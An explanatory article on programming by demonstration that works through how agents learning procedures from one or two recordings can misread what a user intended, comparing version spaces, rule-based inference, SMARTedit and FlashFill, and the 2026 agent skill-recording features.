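# How agents misread user intent when they learn procedures from a few demonstrations

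## What does it mean for an agent to learn a procedure from a demonstration?

In programming by demonstration, a user creates a procedure by performing a task instead of writing code. The user records themselves doing the task once or twice, and software converts the recording, or demonstration, into a procedure that it can run on new cases. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added the method to their AI agents, which are programs that use language models to operate a computer through its ordinary windows and web pages.

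A demonstration shows what the user did but mostly leaves out why, and whether the procedure works on the next case depends on the user's reasons.

Suppose a clerk files an expense while an agent records the steps, so that the agent can file the next claim by itself. The clerk opens the latest email in the inbox, which is unread and comes from Ana Ruiz, and downloads its only attachment, a PDF. On the company's expense site, the clerk enters the amount, picks the category "Travel" and sends the claim to the manager, Lee. This is a typical task. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for the company's recording feature, lists filing an expense first among its suggested uses. In interviews about office procedures reported in *CoScripter* (Leshed, Haber and colleagues, 2008), 14 of 18 employees of a large corporation described the online expense system.

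### What the agent records and what it has to work out

Recorders differ in what they capture. *Ringer* (Barman, Chasins and colleagues, 2016) is a web recorder that logs every browser event, such as a mouse press or a keystroke, along with hundreds of attributes of the page element that received it. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a recorder that captures video of the screen, clicks, typing and anything the user says aloud. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) aligns screen recordings and input events with the accessibility tree, the labelled outline of a window that screen readers use. For the clerk, any of these would yield roughly the same record: a click on the top row of the inbox, a click on a PDF, some digits in a box, a choice from a menu, and a click on "Send".

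A clerk who demonstrates a procedure in silence gives no reasons for the clicks. *SmallStar*, Halbert's account of an office system from the early 1980s, traces this problem to pointing. A user who points at an object has already done the searching or pattern-matching mentally, and the computer receives only the result. In Halbert's example, a user deletes A.BAS and A1.BAS from a list that also contains LETTER.TXT. The same two files would disappear whether the user wanted to remove every file ending in .BAS, every file beginning with A, or only files that meet both conditions.

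An agent could repeat the demonstrated steps literally, as a macro does. Lieberman points out in *Introduction*, which opens a 2001 collection on the subject, that a conventional macro stops working if the slightest detail of its context changes. A macro would be useless to the clerk, because it would type last month's amount into this month's claim. The software has to generalize, which Lieberman calls the field's "central problem".

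To generalize from a demonstration, an agent has to decide which values are parameters, which should change from one run to the next, and which are constants, which should stay the same. The amount on the clerk's claim is clearly a parameter, but "Travel" and "Lee" could be either. *The social scripting continuum* (Udell, 2007) reproduces a script for updating a Facebook status that has both kinds. The web address and button names are fixed, while each user supplies an email address, a password and the status. A single recording can't show which values are parameters, because a field that is constant for one person can be a parameter for a colleague. Among the employees whom Leshed and colleagues interviewed, one typically travelled to the same destination, another flew to many, and a third paid a networking bill with "the same values every month".

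The agent also needs a data description for every object it will touch, which is the rule the procedure uses to pick out that object. *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a 1993 book chapter by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, gives the examples "the first word in the current document" and "a button named SEND". Halbert introduced the idea. Every object in a SmallStar program had a data description, and the user could have the program select a document by name or by position in a folder, accept any document, or ask for one at each run. Asking at each run turns the document into a parameter, so the two decisions are not fully separate. The clerk's email fits at least "the latest email", "the unread email" and "the email from Ana", which all picked out the same row on the day of the recording.

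The agent also has to handle situations that the clerk didn't encounter. The demonstration doesn't show whether to file one claim or one for each unread email, or what to do when there are two attachments or none. The agent needs loops and conditions for these cases, and it must get them from another source, because one uneventful run through the task contains neither.

A related method, programming by example, starts from sample inputs and outputs instead of a sequence of actions. The clerk would give the software a few old receipts with the finished claims, and it would look for a rule that turns receipts into claims. Older writing often uses the two names interchangeably. In the original research, Halbert used "programming by example" for what the later book calls programming by demonstration, and Lieberman treats them as one thing. The distinction is useful because a demonstration also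 contains the intermediate steps.

Earlier systems stored the learned procedure as a program or a script. The 2026 agents store it as a skill, a saved set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a language-model agent follows when a task calls for it. Anthropic describes a skill as a folder with at least one text file, which starts with a name and a description of when to use the skill. A replay is a later run of the learned procedure on a new case. With OpenAI's feature, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and supplies any values that have changed. The clerk's skill is a page or so of prose that includes either "open the latest email" or "open the email from Ana", and the difference may not matter for months.

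### Four ways for the claim to go wrong

Suppose the clerk meant "the email from Ana", because Ana sends the receipts, but the agent learned "the latest email". Next month, a caterer's invoice arrives ten minutes after Ana's message. The agent opens the invoice, downloads the PDF, enters the caterer's amount under "Travel" and sends the claim to Lee. This is intent misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a procedure that fits the demonstration but does something the user did not intend on a new case. The agent's clicks all hit their intended targets, the expense site worked normally, and the clerk demonstrated the task correctly. Rerunning the procedure on the original inbox would not reveal the problem, because Ana's email is the latest one there.

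In an execution error, by contrast, the agent has the right procedure but carries it out badly, say by clicking "Save draft" instead of "Send". Some execution errors look much like misunderstandings. Barman and colleagues describe an Amazon page on which a shopper switches from a black camera to a silver one. The page turns grey while it fetches the new price but still accepts clicks, and anyone who presses "Add to cart" during the wait gets the black camera. Similarly, an agent that sends the clerk's claim before the site has registered "Travel" could file it under the wrong category. Someone who saw only the finished claim might conclude that the agent had misread the clerk's intent, when it had only failed to wait. Ringer deals with this timing problem by replaying a script several times to learn which server responses must arrive before each action.

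Websites also change after the recording. The expense site might rename "Travel" or move the button, and a procedure that was correct in June would then fail in July. Much of the engineering in web recorders addresses this problem. Barman and colleagues logged 1,499 changes to the identifiers of page elements during one minute on an Amazon page, without the page reloading. Their method compares many attributes of each element and chooses the element most similar to the recorded one. In a test on 30 web pages, it still found 83% of the elements after 37 days, 22 percentage points more than the next best method. Of 24 recorded tasks that ran at the start of a three-week trial, 22 still ran at the end.

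Those are good results for durability, but they don't show whether the agent did what the user intended. A Ringer run counts as successful if text the user chose in advance appears on the page, and a message like "Claim sent" would also appear if the agent filed the caterer's invoice. The similarity score, which helps when websites change, can also cause a misgeneralization. In the clerk's inbox, it would act as a data description that nobody chose. The top row has the same position as the recorded row, while an older message from Ana has the same text, and the agent would file the PDF from whichever scored higher.

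The demonstration itself can also be flawed. If the clerk accidentally picks "Travel" for a client dinner, the agent learns the mistake too. Cypher and colleagues list "felicity conditions" for a good demonstration: the user should show all the work, be consistent, make no mistakes and leave out stray actions. Users often break these conditions, and showing all the work is the easiest one to break without noticing. Someone who wants bold italic text but starts with text that is already bold will record only the italics command. Likewise, if the expense form still showed "Travel" from the previous claim, the clerk would not need to touch the menu, so the recording would contain no category step. Errors also survive in scripts that people share. Udell noticed that the fourth step of the Facebook script was originally a click on "Password", which the corrected version changes to "Login".

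The boundaries between these failures are not always clear, but one test sorts most cases. The generalization is at fault if the outcome is wrong even though the user demonstrated exactly what they meant to do, the site has not changed, and the agent carried out its learned procedure without error. By this test, the missing "Travel" step is a flaw in the demonstration, although a better-informed system might have filled it in. The distinction matters because a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. Making an agent click more accurately, for example, would not fix the error with the caterer's invoice and would make it more certain that the claim reaches Lee.

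### From Pygmalion to Record a Skill

Programming by demonstration began as a tool for programmers. Smith's *Pygmalion* describes the system, completed in 1975, that introduced it. To define the factorial function, a programmer picked a number such as 6 and worked out the answer on the screen while the system recorded each action in what Smith called "remember mode". The programmer still had to plan ahead, because the function needs to test whether the number equals 1, and a 6 on the screen gives no visible reason to do so. Smith relied on programmers to know that the test was needed.

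Halbert built SmallStar between 1980 and 1984 for office workers who did not program. It was a working simulation of the Xerox Star office system with a recorder added. SmallStar gave each object a standard data description and left the user to correct it, without trying to infer what the user meant. Myers's *Peridot* describes a tool for designing menus and buttons, finished in 1987, that was among the first to guess the generalization from examples. It used about 60 rules and asked the designer to confirm each guess. When a designer labelled a button with "Bold", the first item in a sample list, Peridot wrote code that used the first item of whatever list came later.

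By 1993 both approaches had clear drawbacks. Cypher and colleagues wrote that people found it easy to instruct systems that infer but had limited control over the resulting behavior, so these systems gained a reputation for being unreliable. Systems without inference gave users more control but required more planning and effort. Cypher and colleagues concluded that programming by demonstration was "not quite ready for the wide world of real users".

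Researchers later tried the approach again on the web. CoScripter, which a large corporation began using in November 2006, recorded browser actions as readable lines such as "click the Search button" and stored them on a wiki where colleagues could edit them. After more than ten months, it had a little over 50 regular users. *Browser Record and Replay as a Building Block* (Chasins, Barman and colleagues, 2015) treated the recorder as a component that other tools could use. Ringer followed a year later and could replay 25 of 34 web tasks, compared with 6 for CoScripter.

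OpenAI released Record & Replay, part of its agent app Codex, on 18 June 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Record and Replay*). On 21 July, Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that Anthropic was rolling out Record a Skill to paying subscribers. In both products, a language model drafts the skill from the recording, and the user can read and change it. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes the result as an "inspectable, editable skill". The old problem remains, because reusing a demonstration still means, as Liao puts it, separating the rules of a workflow from the details of one task.

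The biggest change is in who might record a demonstration. CoScripter had few enough regular users to fit in one large meeting room. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across everything the company offers, but far fewer people can record a task. At launch, the feature ran only on Macs and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Anthropic's version also requires a Mac, as well as a paid plan. Still, these features are offered for ordinary office chores like invoices, weekly sales reports and time-off requests, and most people who do those chores have never written a program.

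They also get less warning than Halbert's users did. SmallStar always described an icon by its name until the user changed the description, so regular users could learn to watch for this. When the clerk presses "Done" in 2026, a language model makes a choice based on that particular recording and writes it as one more step in a page of instructions.

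## Why do a few demonstrations fit many procedures?

The agent writes "open the latest email" into the clerk's skill, but other instructions match the recording equally well. The number of these alternatives depends partly on what the clerk did and partly on what the system can express.

### The version space

Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, treat each demonstrated action as a pair (i, o), where i is the state of the application before the action and o is the state after it. A procedure h is a function from states to states, and it fits the action if h(i) = o. Let H, the system's language, be the set of all procedures it can express, and let D be the demonstrations so far. The version space is

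VS(H, D) = { h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D }

A version space is the set of candidate procedures that fit every demonstration so far. A new demonstration can remove candidates but can't add any. In one of Lau and colleagues' examples, a user opens a newly created file called expenses.doc. "Open the file named expenses.doc" and "open the most recently created file" both account for the change on the screen, so both are in the version space. Once the user creates another file, the two procedures will open different files.

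The choice of H matters as much as the demonstrations. A macro recorder can express only the literal steps, so its version space holds a single procedure, which is usually not the one the user wants. Suppose a designer enlarges H to H′ by adding data descriptions that mention the sender of an email. Every old candidate still fits and some new ones may fit too, so VS(H, D) ⊆ VS(H′, D). The system can now learn "the email from Ana", but it may also learn this when the clerk meant "the latest email". Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, describe an expressive language and learning from very few examples as goals "directly in conflict". A skill written in English can express almost any procedure that the clerk could explain to a colleague, so the 2026 agents have a very expressive H.

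### What the recording leaves open

The clerk's choice of "Travel" could be a constant, a parameter, or something the clerk worked out from elsewhere on the screen. *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (Singh and Gulwani, 2012) shows how easily different readings can fit the same example. In a task from an Excel help forum, a shopkeeper wants a spreadsheet to produce the text "$145.67+0.30*145.67" as the selling price of a stroller. The "30" could be fixed text, the stroller's markup in a table of prices, or the last two characters of its stock number, S30. Some current systems leave part of this decision to the user. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system for professional software in which the user marks the recorded values that should vary between runs.

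The more of the surroundings a system takes into account, the more ways it can describe a piece of data. Cypher and colleagues consider a drawing of an arch in which the user has just added a pillar 40 pixels wide. They list six valid descriptions of that width, including "40 pixels", a third of the pillar's height, and the width of the other pillar. The attachment in Ana's email has at least three descriptions, since it is the first attachment, the only attachment and a PDF.

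When a demonstration includes repeated steps, the agent also has to infer when to stop. If the clerk files three receipts and ends the recording, the intended loop could run three times, once for each unread email, or until the clerk reaches last month's messages. The end of the recording is poor evidence of where the loop should end, because people stop demonstrating when they think they have shown enough. Lau and colleagues include this in their definition of the learning problem, in which the demonstration is only the beginning of the program's full run and the system has to produce the rest.

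A demonstration can depend on conditions that the recording doesn't show. Before pressing "Send", the clerk may have checked that the amount was below the limit for claims without an itemised receipt. Reading a number produces no click, so the recording would look the same if the clerk hadn't checked. *ALLOY* (2025), which describes a system that turns demonstrations into editable workflows, acknowledges that the system, like most current ones, mostly captures how people carry out actions and misses the cues that make those actions appropriate. Xiao and colleagues let users add rules by hand, such as one telling the agent to check a setting after changing it. They argue that experts rely on conventions and checking habits that a recording doesn't fully reveal.

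Every recording also shows the steps in a particular order, whether or not the order matters. The clerk has to open the PDF before typing the amount, because the amount is in the PDF. Entering the amount before the category may just be habit, or the clerk may have learned that this site clears the category whenever the amount changes. According to Cypher and colleagues, people vary the order of steps when it makes no difference to the result. Two demonstrations in different orders would suggest that the order doesn't matter, but a clerk who always uses the same order won't provide them.

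A step can be part of the goal or only a means to it. The clerk downloaded the PDF, perhaps to read the amount, or perhaps because the auditors want a copy on the office computer. Reading the amount in the email preview would be enough in the first case but not in the second. Designers often build one of these interpretations into the system. Metamouse, a drawing program that Cypher and colleagues describe, was designed on the assumption that the goal of every action was to make objects touch in a particular way. The part of Xiao and colleagues' system that interprets a recording, by contrast, explains each recorded action and does not look for another way to get the same result. This approach preserves the auditors' copy, but gives the agent little guidance if the download button disappears.

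Finally, the recording doesn't establish when the procedure applies. The clerk might want it to run whenever Ana writes, on the last Friday of the month, or only on request. The model has seen only one occasion, but it has to state in the skill's description when to use the skill.

### Counting the candidates

Even a short list of readings produces many procedures. If the system considers three descriptions of the email, three of the attachment, three rules for the category and two for the approver, they combine into 54 procedures. All 54 fit the first demonstration, provided that the claim before it was also for travel.

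The clerk then gives a second demonstration. As before, the latest email is unread and has one PDF, but it comes from Ben, and the receipt is from a restaurant. The clerk picks "Meals" and sends the claim to Lee, who manages both Ana and Ben.

| Choice | Readings that fit the first demonstration | Readings that fit both |
|---|---|---|
| Email | latest; latest unread; latest from Ana | latest; latest unread |
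| Attachment | first; PDF; only | first; PDF; only |
| Category | always "Travel"; derived from the merchant; same as the last claim | derived from the merchant |
| Approver | always Lee; the employee's manager | always Lee; the employee's manager |
| **Candidates** | **3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54** | **2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 12** |

The second demonstration rules out "Same as the last claim" because the last claim was the clerk's first demonstration, which was filed under "Travel". The attachment and the approver remain as uncertain as before because nothing about them changed. If the second email had come from Ana with another travel receipt, all 54 candidates would have remained possible.

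Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2018), in *Programming Not Only By Example*, describe a case where a second example adds little. A user shows that "John Smith" should become "J.S." and "Alice Bob" should become "A.B." Both names have two words, so the examples fit a program that takes the initial of every word, one that takes only the first and last initials, and one that takes only the first two. Given "Mary Jane Watson", those programs produce "M.J.W.", "M.W." and "M.J.", respectively.

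The multiplication in the table assumes that any reading of one choice can go with any reading of the others. Lau and colleagues call this an independent join and note that it can admit nonsensical combinations, such as a paste with no earlier cut. When the assumption holds, the totals grow very quickly. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts part of a line of text, which needs a start and an end. Any fitting description of the start can go with any fitting description of the end, so 100 of each would give 10,000 programs. Singh and Gulwani collected 50 spreadsheet problems from help forums and Microsoft's Excel team, and typically found between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ programs that fit the user's examples for a problem.

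Those figures come from programming by example. The intermediate steps in a demonstration rule out programs that reach the same result by another path. But each recorded click needs its own data description, and a long office task has many clicks.

A system can still find the intended program when the version space is huge. Using a ranking that favored certain kinds of program, Singh and Gulwani's software put the intended program first after one example in 35 of the 50 problems, after two in 13, and after three in the remaining 2. Many candidates also behave identically on the cases that arise. In the inbox from the caterer's visit, the caterer's invoice arrived after Ana's travel receipt, and each message has one PDF. If the last claim was for travel, the 54 candidates from the first demonstration produce only three results: 24 candidates file the caterer's invoice under "Travel", 12 file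 it under "Meals", and 18 file Ana's receipt correctly.

How many demonstrations would be enough? Lau and colleagues use a standard bound from learning theory:

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, drawn at random from the cases the procedure will run on, and |H| is the number of procedures in the language. If the intended procedure is in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ every surviving candidate is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of cases. If we allow errors on up to 10% of cases and require 95% confidence, the bound gives 70 demonstrations for a language containing only the 54 procedures and 721 for a language of 10³⁰ procedures. The bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the language, but even 70 demonstrations are impractical for office work, since people in Lau and colleagues' user study did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions.

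The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a well-chosen demonstration can do much better than a random one. If the clerk had recorded the first claim on the day of the caterer's invoice, opening Ana's email while a newer unread message sat above it, that demonstration alone would have ruled out two of the three email readings. But a clerk who doesn't know which readings the system must choose between has no reason to wait for such a day.

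### Why a perfect fit can't settle what the user meant

Two clerks with identical inboxes can record the same clicks even if one means "the email from Ana" and the other means "the latest email". A system that learns only from the recording must give both clerks the same procedure, which will be wrong for one of them once someone other than Ana sends the latest email. A more capable model can't fix this by analyzing the recording more closely, because the recording doesn't show which of the two a clerk meant.

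The model can start with an assumption about what people tend to mean. Lau and colleagues illustrate SMARTedit, their text editor that learns from demonstrations, with a task in which a user presses the delete key fifteen times to remove a comment from a web page's code. "Delete fifteen characters" fits the recording perfectly, but almost nobody wants that. The recording alone gives no reason to doubt this interpretation, so the designers gave the system expectations about which edits people are likely to intend.

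More demonstrations reduce the dependence on assumptions but don't remove it. Lau and colleagues point out that unless the examples cover every possible input, several procedures may still fit them. A learner that has seen only papers by one author could conclude that all authors have the same name. In the web-page task, a second comment in a different place eliminated every rule based on column numbers or on the preceding word. The four remaining rules looked for "<", "<!", "<!-" and "<!--". All four found the next comment, so SMARTedit predicted the user's next move with 100% probability. On a page with ordinary formatting tags, which also begin with "<", the rule that looked only for "<" would stop in the wrong place.

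Taking a majority vote among the candidates doesn't help. On the caterer's inbox, 36 of the 54 candidates select the wrong email, but that majority depends on which descriptions someone put into H. Adding "the top row of the inbox" as a fourth description would enlarge the majority without providing any evidence about the clerk.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result about goals. They assume an observer knows a person's entire policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer would add nothing. They describe the person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases and mistakes the person has. The two must satisfy p(R) = π.

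For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is. The same behavior could therefore come from a person who wants the result and pursues it perfectly, a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, or a person who wants the opposite result and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd ones, which are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer, and reversing the wants barely changes its length. The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, and a contrived language could make it false. They conclude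 that the observer needs assumptions about what the person wants or how the person reasons. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't provide them.

The theorem matters less for an agent that only copies. If the agent knew what the clerk would click in every possible inbox, it could make the same clicks without knowing why. It needs to know the clerk's goal if it does something different, such as reading the amount in a preview instead of downloading the PDF. It also needs to know the goal to recognize a mistake, because a clerk who picks "Travel" for a client dinner by accident makes the same menu choice as a clerk who wants client dinners in that category.

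Singh and Gulwani's ranking favors shorter programs, but its success also depended on assumptions about users. They designed their language around the tasks that spreadsheet users ask about, and the ranking also favors programs with fewer constants, because those are more likely to generalize. These assumptions are good ones for spreadsheets. For the clerk's category, the two preferences conflict, because "always Travel" is the shortest rule but consists of a constant.

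### Rules that need a negative example

Suppose the clerk files receipts only if they come from Ana or Ben. Every receipt the clerk files fits "from Ana or Ben", but it also fits "from anyone at the company" and "from anyone". The broader rules cover every receipt that the narrower one covers, so the clerk could demonstrate the task a hundred times without producing evidence against them. Myers and McDaniel conclude in *Demonstrational Interfaces* that a system can't infer many behaviors, such as those using a Boolean "or", without negative examples, which show when something should not happen.

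A system could guess the "or" by always choosing the narrowest rule that fits. But once the language allows "or", the narrowest rule about senders is a list of everyone who has appeared so far. That list happens to suit this clerk, but it would be wrong for a clerk who accepts receipts from anyone in the company and has so far heard only from Ana and Ben. The two clerks' recordings could again be identical.

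Ordinary work contains few clear negative examples. Cypher and colleagues observe that it is difficult to demonstrate selecting an object because it is *not* red. If the clerk leaves the caterer's invoice unopened, the invoice may not belong in the expense system, or the clerk may be planning to deal with it after lunch. Demonstrations also rarely show when not to run the skill, because people record the days when they file a claim and skip the others. The clerk has to supply the missing evidence deliberately, by rejecting a wrong prediction or stating the exclusion.

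## How did earlier demonstration systems choose among the procedures that fit?

Most users stop after one or two demonstrations, when many procedures still fit. The software can run only one of them, and early designers disagreed about whether the software or the user should choose it.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Topaz, which Myers described in 1998, is a macro recorder for a graphical editor that leaves almost every choice to the user. It records each command and the specific objects the user touched. To generalize an object, the user opens a dialogue box and chooses what the object should stand for in later runs, such as whatever is selected at the time or the result of an earlier command. SmallStar's users edited data descriptions in much the same way.

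People could build elaborate scripts this way. One Topaz script applies De Morgan's law to a circuit diagram by replacing an And gate and its Not gate with an Or gate and two Not gates, then redrawing the connections. But users had to work out how to get the result they wanted, which Myers and McDaniel say often took clever use of Topaz's special features.

Myers and McDaniel say that a system infers if it can act wrongly even when the user has made no mistake. If a system doesn't infer, a wrong generalization is the user's mistake, though the user may not have known there was a choice to make. SmallStar, for example, described a document by its name unless told otherwise. A user who meant "the newest report in the folder" but didn't change the description would get June's report again in July.

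Even Topaz makes one guess, which is that when a script creates an object and then works on it, later runs should work on the newly created object and not the original. Myers and McDaniel consider this guess "almost never wrong". The clerk's choice between "the latest email" and "the email from Ana" is harder because both readings are plausible.

### Peridot's rules

Peridot, the tool for designing menus and buttons, guessed much more. It had about 50 hand-coded rules by Myers and McDaniel's count, or about 60 by Myers's earlier one. Each rule had three parts: a test for whether the objects on the screen matched the rule, a question to the designer about whether to apply it, and an action that generated the code.

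One of Peridot's rules checked whether the centers of two rectangles were approximately equal. The test had to be approximate because people draw imprecisely. If the centers matched, Peridot asked whether the designer wanted one rectangle centered inside the other. If the designer said yes, Peridot generated code that kept it centered.

That tolerance also means that a coincidental alignment can pass the test. Suppose a designer wants a label ten pixels from the left edge of a button, and in the sample drawing this happens to put it near the middle. The test for centering succeeds, so Peridot proposes centering the label. The sample drawing looks right under either rule, but if the designer accepts the proposal, as most did with nearly every proposal, the label will move away from the edge when the button grows.

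Tourmaline, a later system from the same group, applied rules to document formatting. It tried to identify the title, author and affiliation in a single conference heading, and to infer how each should look. Rules like these are easy to build and need only one example. Myers and McDaniel add that regular users may eventually learn all the rules and can then predict what the system will do.

However, a rule-based system can learn only what its designer anticipated. Users could not add rules to most of these systems, and someone able to program a new rule would hardly need to demonstrate anything. Some critics argued that if the possible behaviors are fixed in advance, the designer might as well list them in a menu. A menu would prevent wrong guesses, but users would have to know which generalization they need, as they do with Topaz's dialogue boxes.

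### How SMARTedit combines and weighs candidates

Each of Peridot's rules proposed one generalization. SMARTedit kept every candidate its language could express and used later examples to eliminate the wrong ones. Lau and colleagues made this practical with version space algebra, which builds large sets of candidates from smaller ones.

The smallest spaces hold one type of rule each. One contains "move to row C" for every number C, another contains "move down C rows", and another contains "move to just before the next occurrence of the text T". Two operations combine them:

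- A *union* collects alternatives. The row can come from an absolute number or a relative one, so the space of row rules is the union of those two spaces.
- A *join* combines choices that a procedure has to make together. A cursor position needs a row and a column, so it is a join of the two. A whole program is a join of its actions.

The clerk's expense task has the same structure. The three descriptions of the email form a union, and the email, attachment, category and approver form a join. If the choices are independent, the software can store 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 readings and combine them only when necessary, instead of writing out all 54 procedures.

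The system passes each new example down to the small spaces and removes whatever doesn't fit. For the space of search texts, it needs to store only the longest and shortest texts that still work. Suppose a user moves the cursor to just before "<!--draft" and, in the next example, to just before "<!--old". The longest text that fits both is "<!--". If the cursor also passed a formatting tag such as "<b>" on the way, the shortest is "<!", because a search for "<" alone would have stopped at the tag.

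SMARTedit then weighs the survivors. Let w_i be the weight the designer gives to the i-th space in a union, and P_i(h) the probability of rule h within that space. The probabilities combine as follows:

union: P(h) = Σ w_i P_i(h)

independent join: P(h₁, …, h_n) = P₁(h₁) × … × P_n(h_n)

To predict the next action, SMARTedit runs all the candidates on the current document and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same result:

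P(result) = Σ P(h), over every h that produces that result

The weights can favor the wrong candidate, as Lau and colleagues show with an example of deleting comments from a web page. In their file, the first comment happened to follow the word "sample". After one demonstration, the candidates for the first step included moving to row 4 and column 21, moving forward 42 characters, moving to just after "sample" or "ample", and moving to just before "<!--". SMARTedit's first guess, with a probability of 36%, was to move the cursor to the end of "example" in the next paragraph.

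SMARTedit's designers had assumed that people most often search for texts of about five characters. "Ample" has five, one more than "<!--". SMARTedit ranked the correct position second, with a probability of 26%. Once the user selected that position, the "sample" and "ample" rules no longer fitted, and SMARTedit assigned 93% to the correct position for the third comment.

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, such as numbering citations and reordering columns. One of the researchers, an experienced user, demonstrated each task. The team trained the system on the first repetition and checked whether it got all the others right. If it didn't, they added the second repetition, and so on.

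| Repetitions needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 to 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

The task that needed 19 repetitions involved converting an array of numbers to another format. After two repetitions, SMARTedit handled the next sixteen correctly, so the user would have seen a procedure that worked. The nineteenth crossed a row boundary, where two rules that had always agreed gave different answers, and the wrong one had the higher probability. If that case had come earlier, three repetitions would have been enough.

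Six computer science students also tried the system on seven tasks. They all completed the first six, except for two students who didn't complete the fifth. The seventh needed a nested loop, and only one student managed it that way. The others had trouble because SMARTedit couldn't learn when to leave the inner loop, and the students assumed it would. For these beginners, SMARTedit saved time only on tasks with more than about 15 repetitions.

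### How one mistake empties the version space

Discarding everything that doesn't fit works only if every example is correct. After the clerk's two demonstrations, the remaining readings of the email choice were "latest" and "latest unread". Suppose that on the third claim the clerk accidentally opens the second message in the inbox and files that receipt without noticing. Neither reading fits that click, so the email choice has no candidates left. Since a procedure needs one reading for every choice, the number of possible procedures is 0 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 0, and the system also loses what it had learned about the category.

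*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) describes this behavior in SMARTedit. After a mistaken example, the system makes no predictions, and the user's only option is to start over. The same thing happens when the user's examples are correct but the language can't express the task, so the user can't tell which problem to fix. In the study with students, pressing "Step" on a wrong prediction could also eliminate every candidate procedure, because SMARTedit treated the confirmation as another example.

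SMARTedit tolerates slips that the user corrects within a single action. It compares the document before and after each action, so a typing error followed by a backspace has no effect. Lau and colleagues also point out that, because rules have probabilities, a rule that contradicts an example could keep a small probability instead of being ruled out, and could recover later.

An empty version space at least shows the user that something is wrong, but a slip can also leave a wrong candidate in place. If the clerk had mistakenly opened Ana's most recent message during the second demonstration, with Ben's newer unread one above it, "latest from Ana" would have been the only reading left, and the system would have treated it as certain.

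### How FlashFill ranks programs

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, fills in a column after the user types an example or two. The examples contain the finished text but not the steps that produced it. FlashFill generates programs that build an output by joining pieces, each either fixed text or a copy of part of the input. The programs can also contain loops and conditions.

Many such programs usually fit, and FlashFill needs one of them to fill the cells. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes the original solution, a hand-written order of preference that favors simpler programs. Suppose the input is "Mark Sipser" and the user wants "Sipser":

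| The order prefers | For example |
|---|---|
| copying over fixed text | copy "Sipser" from the input, not always write "Sipser" |
| fewer pieces over more | copy "Sipser" whole, not "Sip" and then "ser" |
| positions found from nearby text over counted ones | start at the last word, not at the sixth character |
| broad types of character over narrow ones | a run of letters, not a run of lowercase letters |

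Gulwani admits that some of these choices are subjective but reports that they worked well. On more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, the tool never needed more than four rounds of interaction, and usually needed just one if the user began with an example of each input format.

Each preference sometimes favors the wrong program. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, discuss a user who wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser". The intended program has three pieces because it copies the initial, adds a period and copies the surname. A program that adds the fixed text "M." and copies the surname has only two. The preference for fewer pieces therefore favors the second program, which turns Louis Johnson into "M.Johnson". Another user wants "Roger" to become "Mr. Roger". Because "Roger" contains an "r", the preference for copying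 supports programs that take the "r" in "Mr." from the name. One that copies the first letter in lowercase would turn Simon into "Ms. Simon".

The two tasks require opposite treatment of a single letter, so a simple preference for copying or for fixed text cannot get both right. Singh and Gulwani replaced the hand-written order with a score that weighs many clues, including the length of a piece, whether it is a capital letter, and whether its neighbors are fixed text. They learned the weights from tasks with five examples each, counting a program as correct if it fitted all five and incorrect if it fitted only some. An algorithm adjusted the weights so that, as often as possible, at least one correct program outscored every incorrect one.

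They compared the two methods on 175 tasks. When they trained on 30% of the tasks and tested on the rest, the learned score needed an average of 1.49 examples per task and the hand-written order needed 4.17. In one such split with 123 test tasks, the learned score got 91 right from a single example, while the hand-written order got none. Gulwani's earlier test of the hand-written order counted rounds of interaction, and a user could give several examples in one round, so its much better-looking results aren't directly comparable.

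Ranking can't help when the intended program isn't among the candidates. Gulwani describes a colleague, Ben Zorn, who wanted to count visits to the pages in a website's "pictures" directory. Zorn's examples kept the visit count for those pages and put 0 for the others. The tool's standard language couldn't look for the word "pictures", but the tool still found a program that worked on his data, because every page he wanted had six slashes in its address and none of the others did. The program would have given 0 for a picture page stored one level higher, and Zorn would have had no reason to suspect that the number of slashes was the cause.

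Gulwani's tool also handled some mistakes better than SMARTedit did. In one case, a user turned "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." and "Mary Leslie" into "Mary, L.", but misspelled Kimberly as "Kimberley" in a third example. The tool put the misspelled example in its own group and looked for a condition on the inputs that would separate it from the others. It found none, so it set the example aside, learned from the other two and offered "Kimberly, J." as a possible correction.

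### Readable steps and repeated rows on the web

Systems that automated tasks on web pages again faced the question of how much to infer. IBM's CoScripter inferred little and stayed close to the recording. Lau describes heuristics that turned each browser action into a readable line of the script. The script had no loops, and a user who wanted a value to vary edited the line. At replay, a parser read each line and looked for the matching action on the current page.

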